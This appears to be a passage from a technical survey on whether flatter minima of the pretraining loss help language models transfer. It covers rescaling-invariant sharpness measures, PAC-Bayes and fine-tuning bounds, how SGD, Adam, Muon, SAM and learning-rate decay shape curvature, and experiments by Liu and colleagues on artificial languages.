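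Raw curvature can still matter for fine-tuning, because gradient descent works in the raw units. Equivalent weights must give the same loss before any training and the same result from a linear probe on the final representation, but they can respond very differently to fine-tuning. One gradient step with step size 0.1 from (1.1, 1.1) lowers the loss from 0.022 to 0.013, while one with the same step size from (11, 0.11) raises it to 2.7. An optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts its step for each weight, would behave differently.

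### Measures that survive rescaling

One reply to the objection is to measure changes in proportion to the weights. In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) define adaptive sharpness as the largest rise in loss over a region that scales with the weights. In the simplest version, a perturbation ε is allowed if the vector of ratios εᵢ/|wᵢ| has length at most ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the region around (1, 1) is a circle of radius 0.1. Around (10, 0.1) it is an ellipse that extends 1 along w₁ and 0.01 along w₂. The highest loss in both regions is about 0.011. Kwon and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling of individual weights that leaves the loss unchanged.

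In practice they add a small constant to each |wᵢ| for numerical stability, which makes the invariance only approximate. They also treat the original measure of Keskar and colleagues, whose box grows with the weights, as a special case. But the sides of that box also include an added constant, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* shows that rescaling can still make the measure large.

Proportional units also remove the discrepancy in the table. Each weight grows by 10 per cent both from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and from (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11). In these units, the distance, the curvature and the nearest minimiser are the same in both cases. One still has to choose whether to take proportions of w* or of w₀, but the choice no longer depends on an arbitrary scale.

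Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, arrive at a similar correction by asking why flatness should help. Suppose a layer has weight matrix w and its input is φ(x), the previous layer's representation of the input x. Changing these features to φ(x) + Aφ(x) has the same effect as changing the weights to w + wA. So a loss that is flat under proportional changes to the weights is also robust to small changes in the features, and new examples differ from training examples by such changes. Their measure, relative flatness, multiplies the trace of each block of the layer's Hessian by the inner product of the corresponding rows of weights, then sums the results. For w₂ in the one-unit network this is w₂² × w₁², which is 1 at every minimiser.

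The measure covers only one layer. The argument requires that the training examples represent the data well and that small changes in the features do not change the right answer. When Petzka and colleagues violated the second condition in artificial data, the correlation between relative flatness and generalisation disappeared. They also assume that each input has only one right answer, which is reasonable for photographs of cats and dogs, but in ordinary text the same words can have many continuations. Their general bound is also weak, because it shrinks only as n^(−2/(4+m)), where n is the number of examples and m is the number of features. With 1,000 features, a million times as much data lowers the bound by less than 3 per cent. They point out that this is a worst case and that real data can behave much better.

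Flatness measures need a further correction for transformers, the networks behind current language models. An attention head compares words using the product of its query and key matrices. Multiplying the first by any invertible matrix and the second by the matching inverse leaves the product unchanged. Proportional units don't correct for these changes, because they mix weights together as well as rescaling them. In a head of width 128, the weights can move in 128², or 16,384, independent directions without changing the function.

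Da Silva and colleagues treat all the weight settings that such a symmetry connects as a single point. They measure a perturbation with a norm that is the same at each of these settings, and follow geodesics, the counterpart of straight lines in a curved space. Approximating the geodesics to first order gives an adaptive sharpness of the older kind. The second-order correction matters in transformers, for which *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) had found little correlation between sharpness and test performance. Da Silva and colleagues report stronger correlations with their geodesic sharpness, although among their image models the sharper ones generalised better.

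An invariant measure can still be uninformative. Petzka and colleagues compared relative flatness with four other measures on 110 minima of a small image classifier. The Fisher–Rao norm, the only other invariant measure, had the weakest correlation with the generalisation gap.

### What PAC-Bayes bounds guarantee

PAC-Bayes bounds, the best-known formal guarantees involving flatness, concern this same gap between training loss and expected loss on new examples of the same task. The bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") compare a prior distribution over the weights, chosen without looking at the training examples, with a posterior distribution that can depend on them. With high probability, the expected loss of weights drawn from the posterior is at most their average training loss plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and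 prior, and shrinks as the number of training examples n grows.

To see where flatness comes in, let both distributions be Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction. Centre the prior on the starting weights and the posterior on the trained weights, a distance d away. The divergence is then d²/(2σ²), so more noise makes the penalty smaller, because the two clouds overlap more. But noise also raises the average training loss by about ½σ²T, where T is the trace of the Hessian. A flat solution can tolerate more noise at the same cost. With a constant k that depends on the range of the loss, the total cost is

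½σ²T + kd²/(2σ²n),

and the best choice of σ reduces it to d√(kT/n). Choosing σ takes some care, since the prior may not depend on the data.

This is again a squared distance times a curvature, but under a square root and divided by n. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) derives a bound of this type for fine-tuning, with the prior centred on the pretrained weights. The bound matters most when the task has few examples and hardly matters for pretraining.

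Other bounds centre the prior on zero, so they use the size of the weights instead of the distance. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that lowers the worst loss within a small radius of the current weights, comes from such a bound. Kwon and colleagues prove a version for adaptive sharpness, but it still contains the squared length of the weights, which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). So their bound changes when the weights are rescaled, even though their sharpness measure doesn't. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that combining sharpness with weight size is at least more robust than using sharpness alone, because rescalings that lower one term often raise the other. In the one-unit network, however, both terms rise together. But since the expected loss depends only on the function, one can evaluate the bound at whichever weights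 give the lowest value among those that compute the same function.

### A bound for fine-tuning

Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, replace the trace with a directional quantity. Let vᵢ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights of layer i. Let ℋᵢ be the largest value, over all possible examples, of vᵢᵀHᵢ⁺vᵢ, where Hᵢ⁺ is the layer's Hessian at the fine-tuned weights with any negative eigenvalues set to zero. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 0.99,

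expected loss ≤ (1 + ε) × training loss + (1 + ε) × √(C/n) × Σᵢ√ℋᵢ + an error of order n^(−3/4),

where C is the largest possible loss and ε is a small positive number.

This guarantee comes closer to the transfer expansion than any other discussed here, because vᵢᵀHᵢvᵢ is a squared distance times a directional sharpness. It uses the curvature of the task's own loss along the direction fine-tuning took. Multiplying one layer by ten and dividing another by ten, in both the pretrained and the fine-tuned weights, leaves every ℋᵢ unchanged.

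The theorem assumes a feed-forward network, independent training examples and a bounded loss. The usual loss for predicting words is unbounded unless it is capped. The loss and the activations must also have smooth first and second derivatives. GELU, a smooth activation common in transformers, meets this condition, but Ju and colleagues leave ReLU for future work. The prior also requires that pretraining hasn't used the task's training examples, which is hard to ensure when the pretraining data come from the whole web.

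One step of the proof is doubtful. To get a directional bound, Ju and colleagues fit the shape of the noise to vᵢ and use the same shape for the prior. They maintain that this choice doesn't depend on the training data, but vᵢ comes from fine-tuning on those data, so it is hard to see how the prior could have been fixed in advance. The version with equal noise in all directions, which leads to the trace, avoids this problem.

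Their measurements also give mixed support for the second-order approximation. They added noise to two image classifiers, compared the rise in loss with the prediction from the Hessian, and report an overall error within 3 per cent. But if the landscape were quadratic, doubling the standard deviation of the noise would quadruple the rise. Doubling it from 0.01 to 0.02 increased the rise about fivefold in the smaller network, from 0.86 to 4.43, and about thirteenfold in the larger one, from 0.39 to 5.03.

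The bound is much tighter than earlier ones. For a network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, Ju and colleagues calculate a gap of at most 2.26, where six earlier bounds gave values from 1.6 million to 10⁶⁹. It is still loose, because random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30 if the loss is the usual cross-entropy. On two language tasks with two classes each, the bounds are 3.83 and 9.71, while guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The measure is probably more useful for ranking methods, since it rose and fell with the observed gap across seven ways of fine-tuning.

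The theorem doesn't determine how well a pretrained model will do on a new task. It limits how much worse a fine-tuned model does on fresh examples than on its training examples, but not the training loss itself. Of two pretrained models with the same gap, one may still do much better because it fits the task better. The theorem also doesn't involve the pretraining loss or its curvature. Ju and colleagues note that the same statement holds for a network trained from random weights, with vᵢ measured from those weights. To conclude that flatter pretraining leads to better fine-tuning, one would have to show that flatter pretraining makes the ℋᵢ smaller without raising the fine-tuned model's training loss. One also can't compute the ℋᵢ until fine-tuning is over. Liu and colleagues do prove a result about transfer itself, but for an artificial language of matching brackets.

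A general theorem that flatter is better seems unlikely, even for a single task. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and found that whether flatness implies good performance on new data depends on the data and the architecture. In some cases it provably does. In others, some of the flattest models perform badly. Sharpness-minimising algorithms also find models that perform badly in some of these cases, but in the rest they find good ones. So even when a method like SAM improves a model, the lower sharpness may not be the reason.

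## What makes pretraining end in a flat or a sharp place?

A large network has many minimisers with the same loss, and the training method determines which one it reaches. The loss L = ½(1 + y²)x², with weights x and y, illustrates how training can favour the flatter ones. Every point with x = 0 is a minimiser, so the minimisers form the floor of a valley that runs along y. The curvature is 1 + y² across the valley and zero along the floor, so the trace and the top eigenvalue of the Hessian are both 1 + y². They equal 5 at y = 2 and 1 at y = 0, where the valley is widest.

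The gradient is zero everywhere on the floor, so gradient descent does not move weights that settle there towards the wider part. At a distance x from the floor, however, the loss has a slope of yx² along the valley, so gradient descent moves the weights towards y = 0, where the valley is widest. Anything that keeps the weights off the floor, such as gradient noise, large training steps or SAM, therefore pushes them towards flatter minimisers.

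### Gradient noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of B examples, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the true one. If a classifier fits every training example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero at the minimum, so the noise vanishes. Earlier proofs that SGD drifts towards flat minima therefore assumed that random errors were added to the labels. Liu and colleagues point out that language modelling has gradient noise without these errors, because the same words can have several continuations. Even a model with the correct probabilities has a positive loss and a noisy gradient.

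Suppose the next word is "yes" 80 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise, and a single weight sets the predicted probability of "yes" through the logistic function. At the best value of the weight, the average loss is still 0.50. The gradient is −0.2 when the word is "yes" and 0.8 when it is "no", so it averages to zero and has a variance of 0.16. The second derivative of the loss is 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.16.

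The two numbers agree because the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients equals the Hessian whenever the predicted probabilities match the true ones (the Bartlett identity). For a word with predicted probability p, the second derivative of −log p is (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ − ∇²p/p. Averaging ∇²p/p over the possible words gives the second derivative of the sum of their probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always 1. This leaves the average of the first term, which is the covariance.

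SGD therefore has the most noise in the steepest directions. At a place in the valley with curvature k, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηk, where η is the learning rate, and adds noise with variance η²k/B. For small η, the two effects balance when the variance of x is about η/(2B). The curvature cancels, because steeper walls pull the weights back harder but also bring more noise. The average loss is then ½k × η/(2B), or ηk/(4B), which is lower where the valley is wider. With many steep directions, the average loss above the floor is η/(4B) times the trace, and SGD slowly moves downhill on this average. If Γ is the set of minimisers, the weights follow

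dw/dt = −(1/4B) ∇_Γ Tr H(w),

where ∇_Γ is the part of the gradient that points along Γ, and one unit of t corresponds to 1/η² steps. Liu and colleagues prove that, as η shrinks to zero, the distribution of the weights after K/η² steps converges to the solution of this equation at t = K.

The drift can be very slow. In the two-weight valley, y halves in about 14,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and one example per batch. Either raising the batch size to 100 or lowering the learning rate to 0.001 alone increases this to about 1.4 million steps. A larger batch need not lead to a sharper place if the learning rate grows with it. Doubling both doubles the drift per step, so the drift per training example stays the same.

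The theorem starts from a global minimiser and assumes that the minimisers form a smooth surface on which the Hessian always has the same number of nonzero eigenvalues. It covers plain SGD with vanishingly small steps and fresh examples. Real pretraining breaks most of these conditions. Language models stop well above the lowest attainable loss, and Cai, Huang and colleagues found some negative curvature, which can't occur at a minimiser, in all their language-model runs (*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, 2026). On two artificial datasets, Liu and colleagues did see the Hessian's trace fall after the pretraining loss had converged. But they trained with batches of 4,096 and with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, so the theorem doesn't predict this result.

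The trace can also fall without the model's function changing. If the target in the one-unit network of the previous section were noisy, SGD would drift from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), which gives the same function, and the trace would fall from about 100 towards 2.

### What Adam lowers instead

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, extend the theory of slow drift to Adam. They prove that when the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, SGD lowers the Hessian's trace, while Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of its diagonal entries. The square roots appear because Adam divides by the typical size of each weight's gradient, which under this condition is proportional to the square root of the weight's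 curvature.

This measure depends on how the steep directions line up with the individual weights. The bowl from the first section, with curvature 4 along x and 0.1 along y, scores 2.32. Rotating it by 45 degrees makes both diagonal entries 2.05 and raises the score to 2.86, although the trace and the top eigenvalue don't change. Adam can even be biased toward a higher trace, because diagonal entries of 5 and 0 (trace 5) score 2.24, while 2 and 2 (trace 4) score 2.83.

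So Adam tends to concentrate curvature in few weights. Li and colleagues found that Adam recovered the right solution from less data than SGD in a regression problem where only a few inputs mattered, but not in a matrix problem whose structure didn't align with single weights. Their theorem assumes that the minimisers form a smooth surface, that the step size approaches zero, and that the average of squared gradients changes more and more slowly as the steps shrink. It also leaves out weight decay. They cite an earlier analysis of Adam, without gradient noise and over shorter periods, which found that Adam tends towards higher sharpness when it averages squared gradients over more steps than it averages gradients, as it usually does. It is therefore unclear which tendency dominates in language-model pretraining.

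### Large steps and the edge of stability

Gradient descent on a quadratic with curvature λ and learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimiser by 1 − ηλ at each step. If λ is 4, a learning rate of 0.4 gives a factor of −0.6, so the weights overshoot but get closer with each step. At 0.5 the factor is −1, and they bounce back and forth for ever. At 0.6 it is −1.4, and the distance grows 29-fold in ten steps. Gradient descent diverges in any direction where the curvature exceeds 2/η.

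If the curvature varies, training can exceed this limit without diverging. For example, a run could start in the valley at x = 0.1 and y = 2, where the curvature is 5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the limit is 4, so the bounces grow, reaching about 0.5 in five steps. That is far enough from the floor for the slope along the valley to push y down. By the tenth step the bounces have almost died out, y is about 1.27 and the curvature is 2.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20, so x shrinks from the start and the run ends with a curvature of about 5.

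Cai and colleagues describe what Jeremy Cohen and others observed in 2021 when they trained networks with a fixed learning rate η and computed every step from the full dataset. The top eigenvalue rose to about 2/η and hovered there. The loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. Cohen and others named this regime the edge of stability.

The valley explains why sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), earlier work assumed the rise without identifying a mechanism. Its experiments with several optimisers found that sharpness increases only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the learning rate leaves room for it to rise. So 2/η is better understood as an upper limit on sharpness than as a value that training moves it towards. A smaller learning rate permits sharper solutions, but something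 else has to move the weights to them.

For Adam, the ceiling applies to a rescaled Hessian, which accounts for the different step size of each weight. Kalra and colleagues derive a ceiling of (2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where γ is the strength of weight decay and β₁ is the share of the old average gradient that Adam keeps at each step. With η = 0.001, γ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, it is about 38,000. This ceiling doesn't limit the top eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian, because Adam takes smaller steps in weights with large gradients, so it can tolerate more curvature there.

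Cai and colleagues tested whether language models train at such an edge. They took more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs of models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, cancelled the negative curvature, and simulated further training at various learning rates. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at the run's actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate, so the run was close to the edge.

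Many, but not all, checkpoints were similarly close. In a small model, training spent more time at the edge with batches of 512 or 1,024 than with batches of 256. Cai and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and other settings along with the batch size, so batch size wasn't the only difference between runs. The stability limit also depends on how curvature varies between batches, so the top eigenvalue alone isn't enough to find it.

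### What happens when the learning rate decays

Developers usually shrink the learning rate late in pretraining because bouncing raises the loss. In the gradient-noise calculation, the average loss above the valley floor is proportional to the learning rate η. But cutting the learning rate to a tenth also slows the drift from gradient noise by a factor of a hundred per step and raises the ceiling on sharpness about tenfold.

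Kalra and colleagues tracked rescaled sharpness in small language models trained with AdamW. It fell as the learning rate rose during warm-up, stayed near the ceiling while the rate was constant for most of the run, and rose again as the rate decayed. In the released model OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness fell early on and then rose through the rest of its pretraining on 4 trillion tokens. It rose further in the next stage, on 50 billion tokens. Because the learning rate fell during almost all of this training, these measurements can't separate the effect of decay from that of longer training.

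Rofin and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to the weights of successive checkpoints from five released models and measured how much the predictions changed, in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Sharpness by this measure increased over pretraining. The developers of two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had kept the learning rate constant for a long period before lowering it. In these two models, sharpness stayed level during that period and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall.

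For small noise, this measure approximates the trace, whereas the edge of stability limits a top eigenvalue. Rofin and colleagues compared the measure with the true top eigenvalue in a model with 14 million weights, and the two moved closely together through pretraining. It is unknown whether they do so in models hundreds of times larger.

Rofin and colleagues also tried a direct test. They continued the pretraining of SmolLM3 from a late checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a linear decay to zero over the second half. Sharpness didn't rise as expected. Its curves were similar in the two runs, and both seemed to fall slightly. They suggest that the run was too short, or that their switch to a different training corpus disturbed it. They acknowledge that their evidence for the link is only correlational.

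The failed test doesn't refute the link, but it removes what would have been the best evidence for it at this scale. The timing of the rise in the released models is suggestive, but developers sometimes change the data when they lower the learning rate, as they did in the last stage of OLMo-2. The small runs by Kalra and colleagues are important because the change in sharpness followed the schedule within a single training setup. Rofin and colleagues also cite Yano and colleagues for the finding that decay leads into sharper regions. Yano and colleagues estimated the trace every 4,000 steps on held-out examples from both the fine-tuning data and the pretraining corpus. This is closer to what the expansion for transfer requires, since it includes the curvature of a downstream loss.

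Cai and colleagues found that sharpness doesn't always rise all the way to the new ceiling. Training left the edge of stability after an abrupt drop in the learning rate. In some runs it later returned as the landscape became sharper relative to the step size, but after a large enough drop it stayed well within the stable range for the rest of the run.

Results from image classifiers suggest the opposite. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the adaptive sharpness of a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

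| Optimiser | Constant learning rate | Linear decay |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2.06 | 0.32 |
| Adam | 1.93 | 0.56 |
| Muon | 0.82 | 0.71 |

All three optimisers ended in flatter places with learning-rate decay. Čović and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each combination, so the learning-rate schedule isn't the only difference between the columns. The way they measured sharpness may also contribute to the gap. Weights that are still bouncing lie on the walls of the valley, where the slope adds to the largest nearby rise in loss even if the curvature is low.

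### Muon

Muon is a newer optimiser that keeps a running average of the gradients for each layer's weight matrix. It makes the singular values of that average roughly equal, so that a few directions don't dominate the step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, compared Muon with Adam on a language model with 124 million weights. At equal validation loss, the two optimisers' steps were about the same length, but the directional sharpness along Adam's steps was on average 1.76 times that along Muon's.

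This helps explain why Muon trains faster, since less curvature along a step means that the step achieves more of its expected reduction in loss. It doesn't show that Muon ends in a flatter place, because Adam could be stepping along higher-curvature directions of a landscape whose Hessian trace and top eigenvalue are no higher than Muon's. The results in the table are also inconclusive, since Muon had the lowest adaptive sharpness at a constant learning rate but the highest with decay.

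The usual limit on sharpness may not apply to Muon. In a separate experiment, Čović and colleagues trained a small network on 1,600 images, using all of them for every step. Muon's rescaled sharpness went above the limit that works for Adam-like optimisers, but training didn't diverge. They suspect that Muon's steps are poorly aligned with the steepest directions, and leave its true stability limit as an open question. Until that limit is known, there is no simple formula for how much extra sharpness a lower learning rate permits with Muon.

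A model's sensitivity to further training can depend on the optimiser's running averages as well as on the curvature at the weights. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) disturbed the weights of a 77-million-weight language model by a relative amount of about 10⁻⁵, then continued training it on the same batches as an undisturbed copy. 200 steps later, the two copies' updates differed by 96 per cent of their size if the disturbance came at step 2,000, but by only 4 per cent if it came at step 4,000. Disturbing AdamW's running averages instead of the weights had effects of similar size on average, so measuring only the curvature at the weights would miss this part of the sensitivity.

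### Sharpness-aware minimisation

SAM seeks flatness explicitly. For a radius ρ and the pretraining loss P, its objective is

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of P(w + ε).

Finding the true maximum at every step would take far too much computation, so SAM approximates it with a single uphill step. It computes the gradient g at the current weights w and moves to w + ρg/‖g‖. It computes a second gradient there, then returns to w and uses that gradient to take an ordinary training step.

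In the valley, suppose the weights are at x = 0.01 and y = 2, and ρ is 0.05, the radius Watts and colleagues use. The ordinary gradient is 0.05 across the valley and only 0.0002 along it. SAM's uphill step goes almost straight up the wall, to x = 0.06, where the gradient along the valley is 0.0072. SAM therefore pushes y towards the flat end 36 times as hard as ordinary gradient descent. Unlike the push from gradient noise, SAM's push doesn't fade relative to the gradient as the learning rate decays, because ρ sets how far from the valley floor SAM measures the gradient.

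The batch size affects which kind of sharpness SAM lowers. Watts and colleagues cite theoretical work by Wen and others that links the trace to batches of one example and the top eigenvalue to full batches. The two-weight bowl shows why. Its loss, 2x² + 0.05y², could be the average of two examples with losses 4x² and 0.1y². If both examples are in the same batch, the worst direction is x, with curvature 4, the top eigenvalue. If each is in its own batch, the worst direction is x for the first, with curvature 8, and y for the second, with curvature 0.2. The average of these two curvatures is 4.1, the trace.

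The correspondence is exact here because each example has curvature in only one direction. A prediction over many possible words usually has curvature in several directions, so the correspondence is approximate for language models. Watts and colleagues train with small batches and expect SAM to lower a quantity close to the trace.

The second gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Watts and colleagues therefore also tried using SAM only in the final phase, while the learning rate decays. They applied it to OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, so SAM added about 1 per cent to the total computation.

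## Do flatter models transfer better when their pretraining loss is the same?

A model with a lower pretraining loss usually does better on downstream tasks, so a test of flatness needs models with equal pretraining loss. Liu and colleagues ran the founding experiments on language models in 2022. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian of the pretraining loss, and transfer mainly by linear probing. In all their comparisons at equal loss, the models with the lower trace transferred better.

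### Text with known probabilities

On real text, nobody knows the lowest attainable loss, so two models with the same loss may both be far above it and make quite different mistakes. Liu and colleagues used artificial languages in which they could calculate the true probability of every word. They trained masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. The true probability of a candidate word is the probability of the sentence that contains it, divided by the total for all candidates. If only two words fit a gap, and the completed sentences have probabilities 0.0003 and 0.0001, the true probabilities are 75 and 25 per cent. The lowest possible average loss at that gap is 0.56, which a model reaches by predicting exactly these probabilities.

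Liu and colleagues say a model is in the saturation regime when its predictions equal the true probabilities. All such models have the lowest possible loss, so any difference in how well they transfer must have a cause other than loss.

One of the languages came from a probabilistic grammar, which starts from a single symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with pairs of others, using randomly chosen rules, until it has a sentence of up to 32 words. The downstream tasks were to identify which of 50 symbols a stretch of 32, 16 or 8 words grew from (tasks A, B and C). Another language came from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between 100 hidden states and emits a word in each. The task was to identify the state at a given position. A more realistic language consisted of sentences sampled from OPT, a language model with 125 million weights, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens.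 Its downstream tasks were two standard tests in ordinary English, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and SST-2 (whether a film review is positive).

### Training longer and scaling up

Liu and colleagues first kept training after the pretraining loss had levelled off. On the grammar, a transformer with 235 million weights gained 1.6 percentage points on task C while its trace fell from 9.95 at the third of eleven checkpoints to 7.84 at the last. On the hidden Markov text, a smaller recurrent network gained 4.0 points while its trace fell from 1.63 at the third of nine checkpoints to 1.31 at the last.

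They trained these two networks with plain SGD instead of AdamW to test their theorem about gradient noise. But at their learning rate of 0.001 and usual batch size of 4,096, the trace would have to change by about 600 per unit of distance in weight space for the predicted drift to lower it by 2 over 95,000 steps. That seems steep for a trace of around 10, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

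Larger models also transferred better. Among transformers with 9 million to 950 million weights, all trained on the grammar to losses between 3.204 and 3.208, as size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and probe accuracy on task B rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent.

A trace is a sum over all weights, so comparing it between networks of different sizes needs some justification. Liu and colleagues treat each small transformer as a special case of the largest one, so that every model has the same architecture. They widen the small model by duplicating its units and shrinking the weights to keep the output the same, and they deepen it by adding layers whose weights are all zero, which pass their input through unchanged. This construction also gives a reason to expect larger models to be flatter, because the large architecture contains a copy of every small model, so its flattest minimiser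 is at least as flat as theirs.

The comparison between sizes depends on how one embeds the small model in the larger one. The one-unit network from earlier has a trace of 2 at (1, 1). Replacing the unit with two copies and dividing every weight by √2 leaves both the function and the trace unchanged. Leaving the incoming weights at 1 and halving the outgoing ones also preserves the function, but raises the trace to 2.5. With ten copies and outgoing weights of 1/10, the trace would be 10.1. Liu and colleagues chose a natural method, which preserves the trace exactly in simple networks and for most of the weights in transformers.

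### Changing the training method

The remaining comparison holds the architecture fixed at 235 million weights and changes the training objective. Liu and colleagues trained one model normally and another adversarially, to have a low pretraining loss but poor features. The adversarial method repeatedly fits a linear probe to one set of task examples, then changes the features to raise the probe's loss on a second set, while continuing to lower the pretraining loss.

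In the 2023 version of the study, Liu and colleagues added a comparison on real text. They pretrained three transformers, each with 330 million weights, on BookCorpus, a collection of novels. The first used two standard forms of regularisation, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The second used neither, and the third used SAM instead. They then fine-tuned all three on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

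| Text | Training method | Pretraining loss | Trace | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Normal | 3.20 | 8.01 | 55.7% (task C) |
| Grammar | Adversarial | 3.20 | 19.34 | 50.2% (task C) |
| BookCorpus | Dropout and weight decay | 1.85 | 24.55 | 62.9% (RTE) |
| BookCorpus | Neither | 1.85 | 34.91 | 60.2% (RTE) |
| BookCorpus | SAM only | 1.89 | 22.15 | 62.5% (RTE) |

The flatter model did better in both pairs with equal losses. SAM recovered most of the accuracy lost by removing regularisation, even though its pretraining loss was slightly higher. But the SAM model was not the most accurate of the three on either RTE or SST-2, although it was the flattest.

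The differences on RTE are small. Its standard development set has 277 examples, so 2.7 points is about seven answers. Besides changing the trace, removing regularisation widened the gap between the loss on the training text and on fresh text to 0.13, so the unregularised model had partly memorised its corpus.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model with 25 million weights on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Between 400,000 and 1.4 million steps, its accuracy on SST-2 rose by 1.25 points and its estimated trace fell by 0.67, or about 5 per cent. Such a small model is far from the lowest attainable loss on web text, so further progress on the pretraining task may have contributed to the gain in accuracy. Outside the saturation regime, their estimate from squared gradients also gives the trace of a related matrix, the Fisher information, rather than that of the Hessian.

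### Perfect predictions with poor features

A large enough transformer could in principle act as a lookup table that returns the true word probabilities for every masked sentence, which would give it the lowest possible pretraining loss. Liu and colleagues used this model as a comparison without training it. They calculated the probabilities directly and trained a linear probe on them.

The probe on the true probabilities reached 71.2 per cent on task A, compared with 89.9 per cent for the normally trained transformer and 83.1 per cent for the adversarial one. On task B the figures were 39.7, 49.2 and 42.3 per cent. So the grammar's symbols were easier to read off from the trained transformers' features than from the true probabilities.

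The lookup table also answers a possible objection to the adversarial comparison, that the models' small remaining errors happened to matter for the tasks. The normal model's loss exceeded the minimum of 3.196 by 0.008 and the adversarial model's by 0.010. The table makes no such errors and still transfers worst of all. This is strong evidence that the pretraining loss doesn't determine transfer, but it isn't evidence about flatness, because a table that exists only as a list of probabilities has no weights and so has no trace.

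### Why the expansion can't explain these results

The expansion for transfer describes D(w₀), the downstream loss before any fine-tuning. In the saturation regime, all models make identical predictions on text from the pretraining distribution. If the downstream task is to predict words in such text, the models all have the same D(w₀), however flat or sharp they are. The quadratic term can still differ between models, but only if the floor differs by the opposite amount.

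Liu and colleagues found differences in transfer because their tasks discard the original output layer and train a new one. A linear probe keeps the rest of the network fixed, so only its features matter, not the distance to a better setting of the weights. If flatness helps here, it must be because flat solutions tend to have better features.

### A case where the flattest model provably transfers

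Liu and colleagues prove such a result for a language of brackets. Each sentence has T brackets, half of them left and half right, and one bracket is hidden. The model can identify it by counting the others. If they include one more right bracket than left, the hidden one is a left bracket. The downstream task is to report the surplus of right brackets in a random string, which need not balance. The model has a single attention layer followed by a layer of ReLU neurons, and the loss is the squared error.

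One way to solve the pretraining task is to count brackets, which takes only two neurons, one that responds to a surplus of right brackets and one to a surplus of left brackets. Another way, which doesn't involve counting, is to give a huge number of neurons random incoming weights and then choose outgoing weights that make their contributions add up to the right answer on every pretraining sentence. Liu and colleagues show that such solutions exist, with a number of neurons that grows roughly as 2ᵀ.

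The trace distinguishes the two because, when the loss is zero, it equals the average squared length of the gradient of the model's output. Consider an active neuron with activation a and outgoing weight u, and let h be the input it receives from the attention layer. Up to a constant, the neuron adds

a² + u²‖h‖² ≥ 2‖h‖ · |u|a

to the squared length. The product |u|a is the size of the neuron's contribution to the output. Summing over neurons, the trace is at least proportional to the total size of all contributions, whatever their signs. If one neuron contributes 1 to produce an output of 1, the total is 1. If two neurons contribute 3 and −2, the output is the same but the total is 5. Cancellation therefore raises the lower bound on the trace, and the random solution has a lot of it.

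The trace reaches its minimum only if active neurons never cancel and each one satisfies a = |u|‖h‖. The second condition removes the freedom to make a solution look sharper or flatter by rescaling. Liu and colleagues show that for sentences of at least six brackets, these conditions force every active neuron to give equal weight to all positions, and so to count. They prove that if a new output layer is fitted to n downstream examples on top of the flattest solution, using the smallest weights that fit them, the downstream loss is exactly zero with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

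The stated probability seems slightly too high. The only cases written out in the proof are surpluses of 1 and −1, which can't occur in a complete string of even length. The argument should still work, because the neurons respond in proportion to the surplus, but the examples must include at least one string with a positive surplus and one with a negative surplus. With six brackets and ten examples, this fails about 3 per cent of the time, while the theorem allows only 0.1 per cent.

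More importantly, the theorem applies only to the flattest solution. It doesn't imply that the flatter of two ordinary solutions transfers better, or that training would find the flattest one. Liu and colleagues expect that a more general proof would need new theoretical tools.

### How much the experiments establish

The experiments give many data points, but few are independent. Checkpoints from one run are successive states of the same model, and any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy if accuracy is also rising. Each comparison of training methods uses two or three models.

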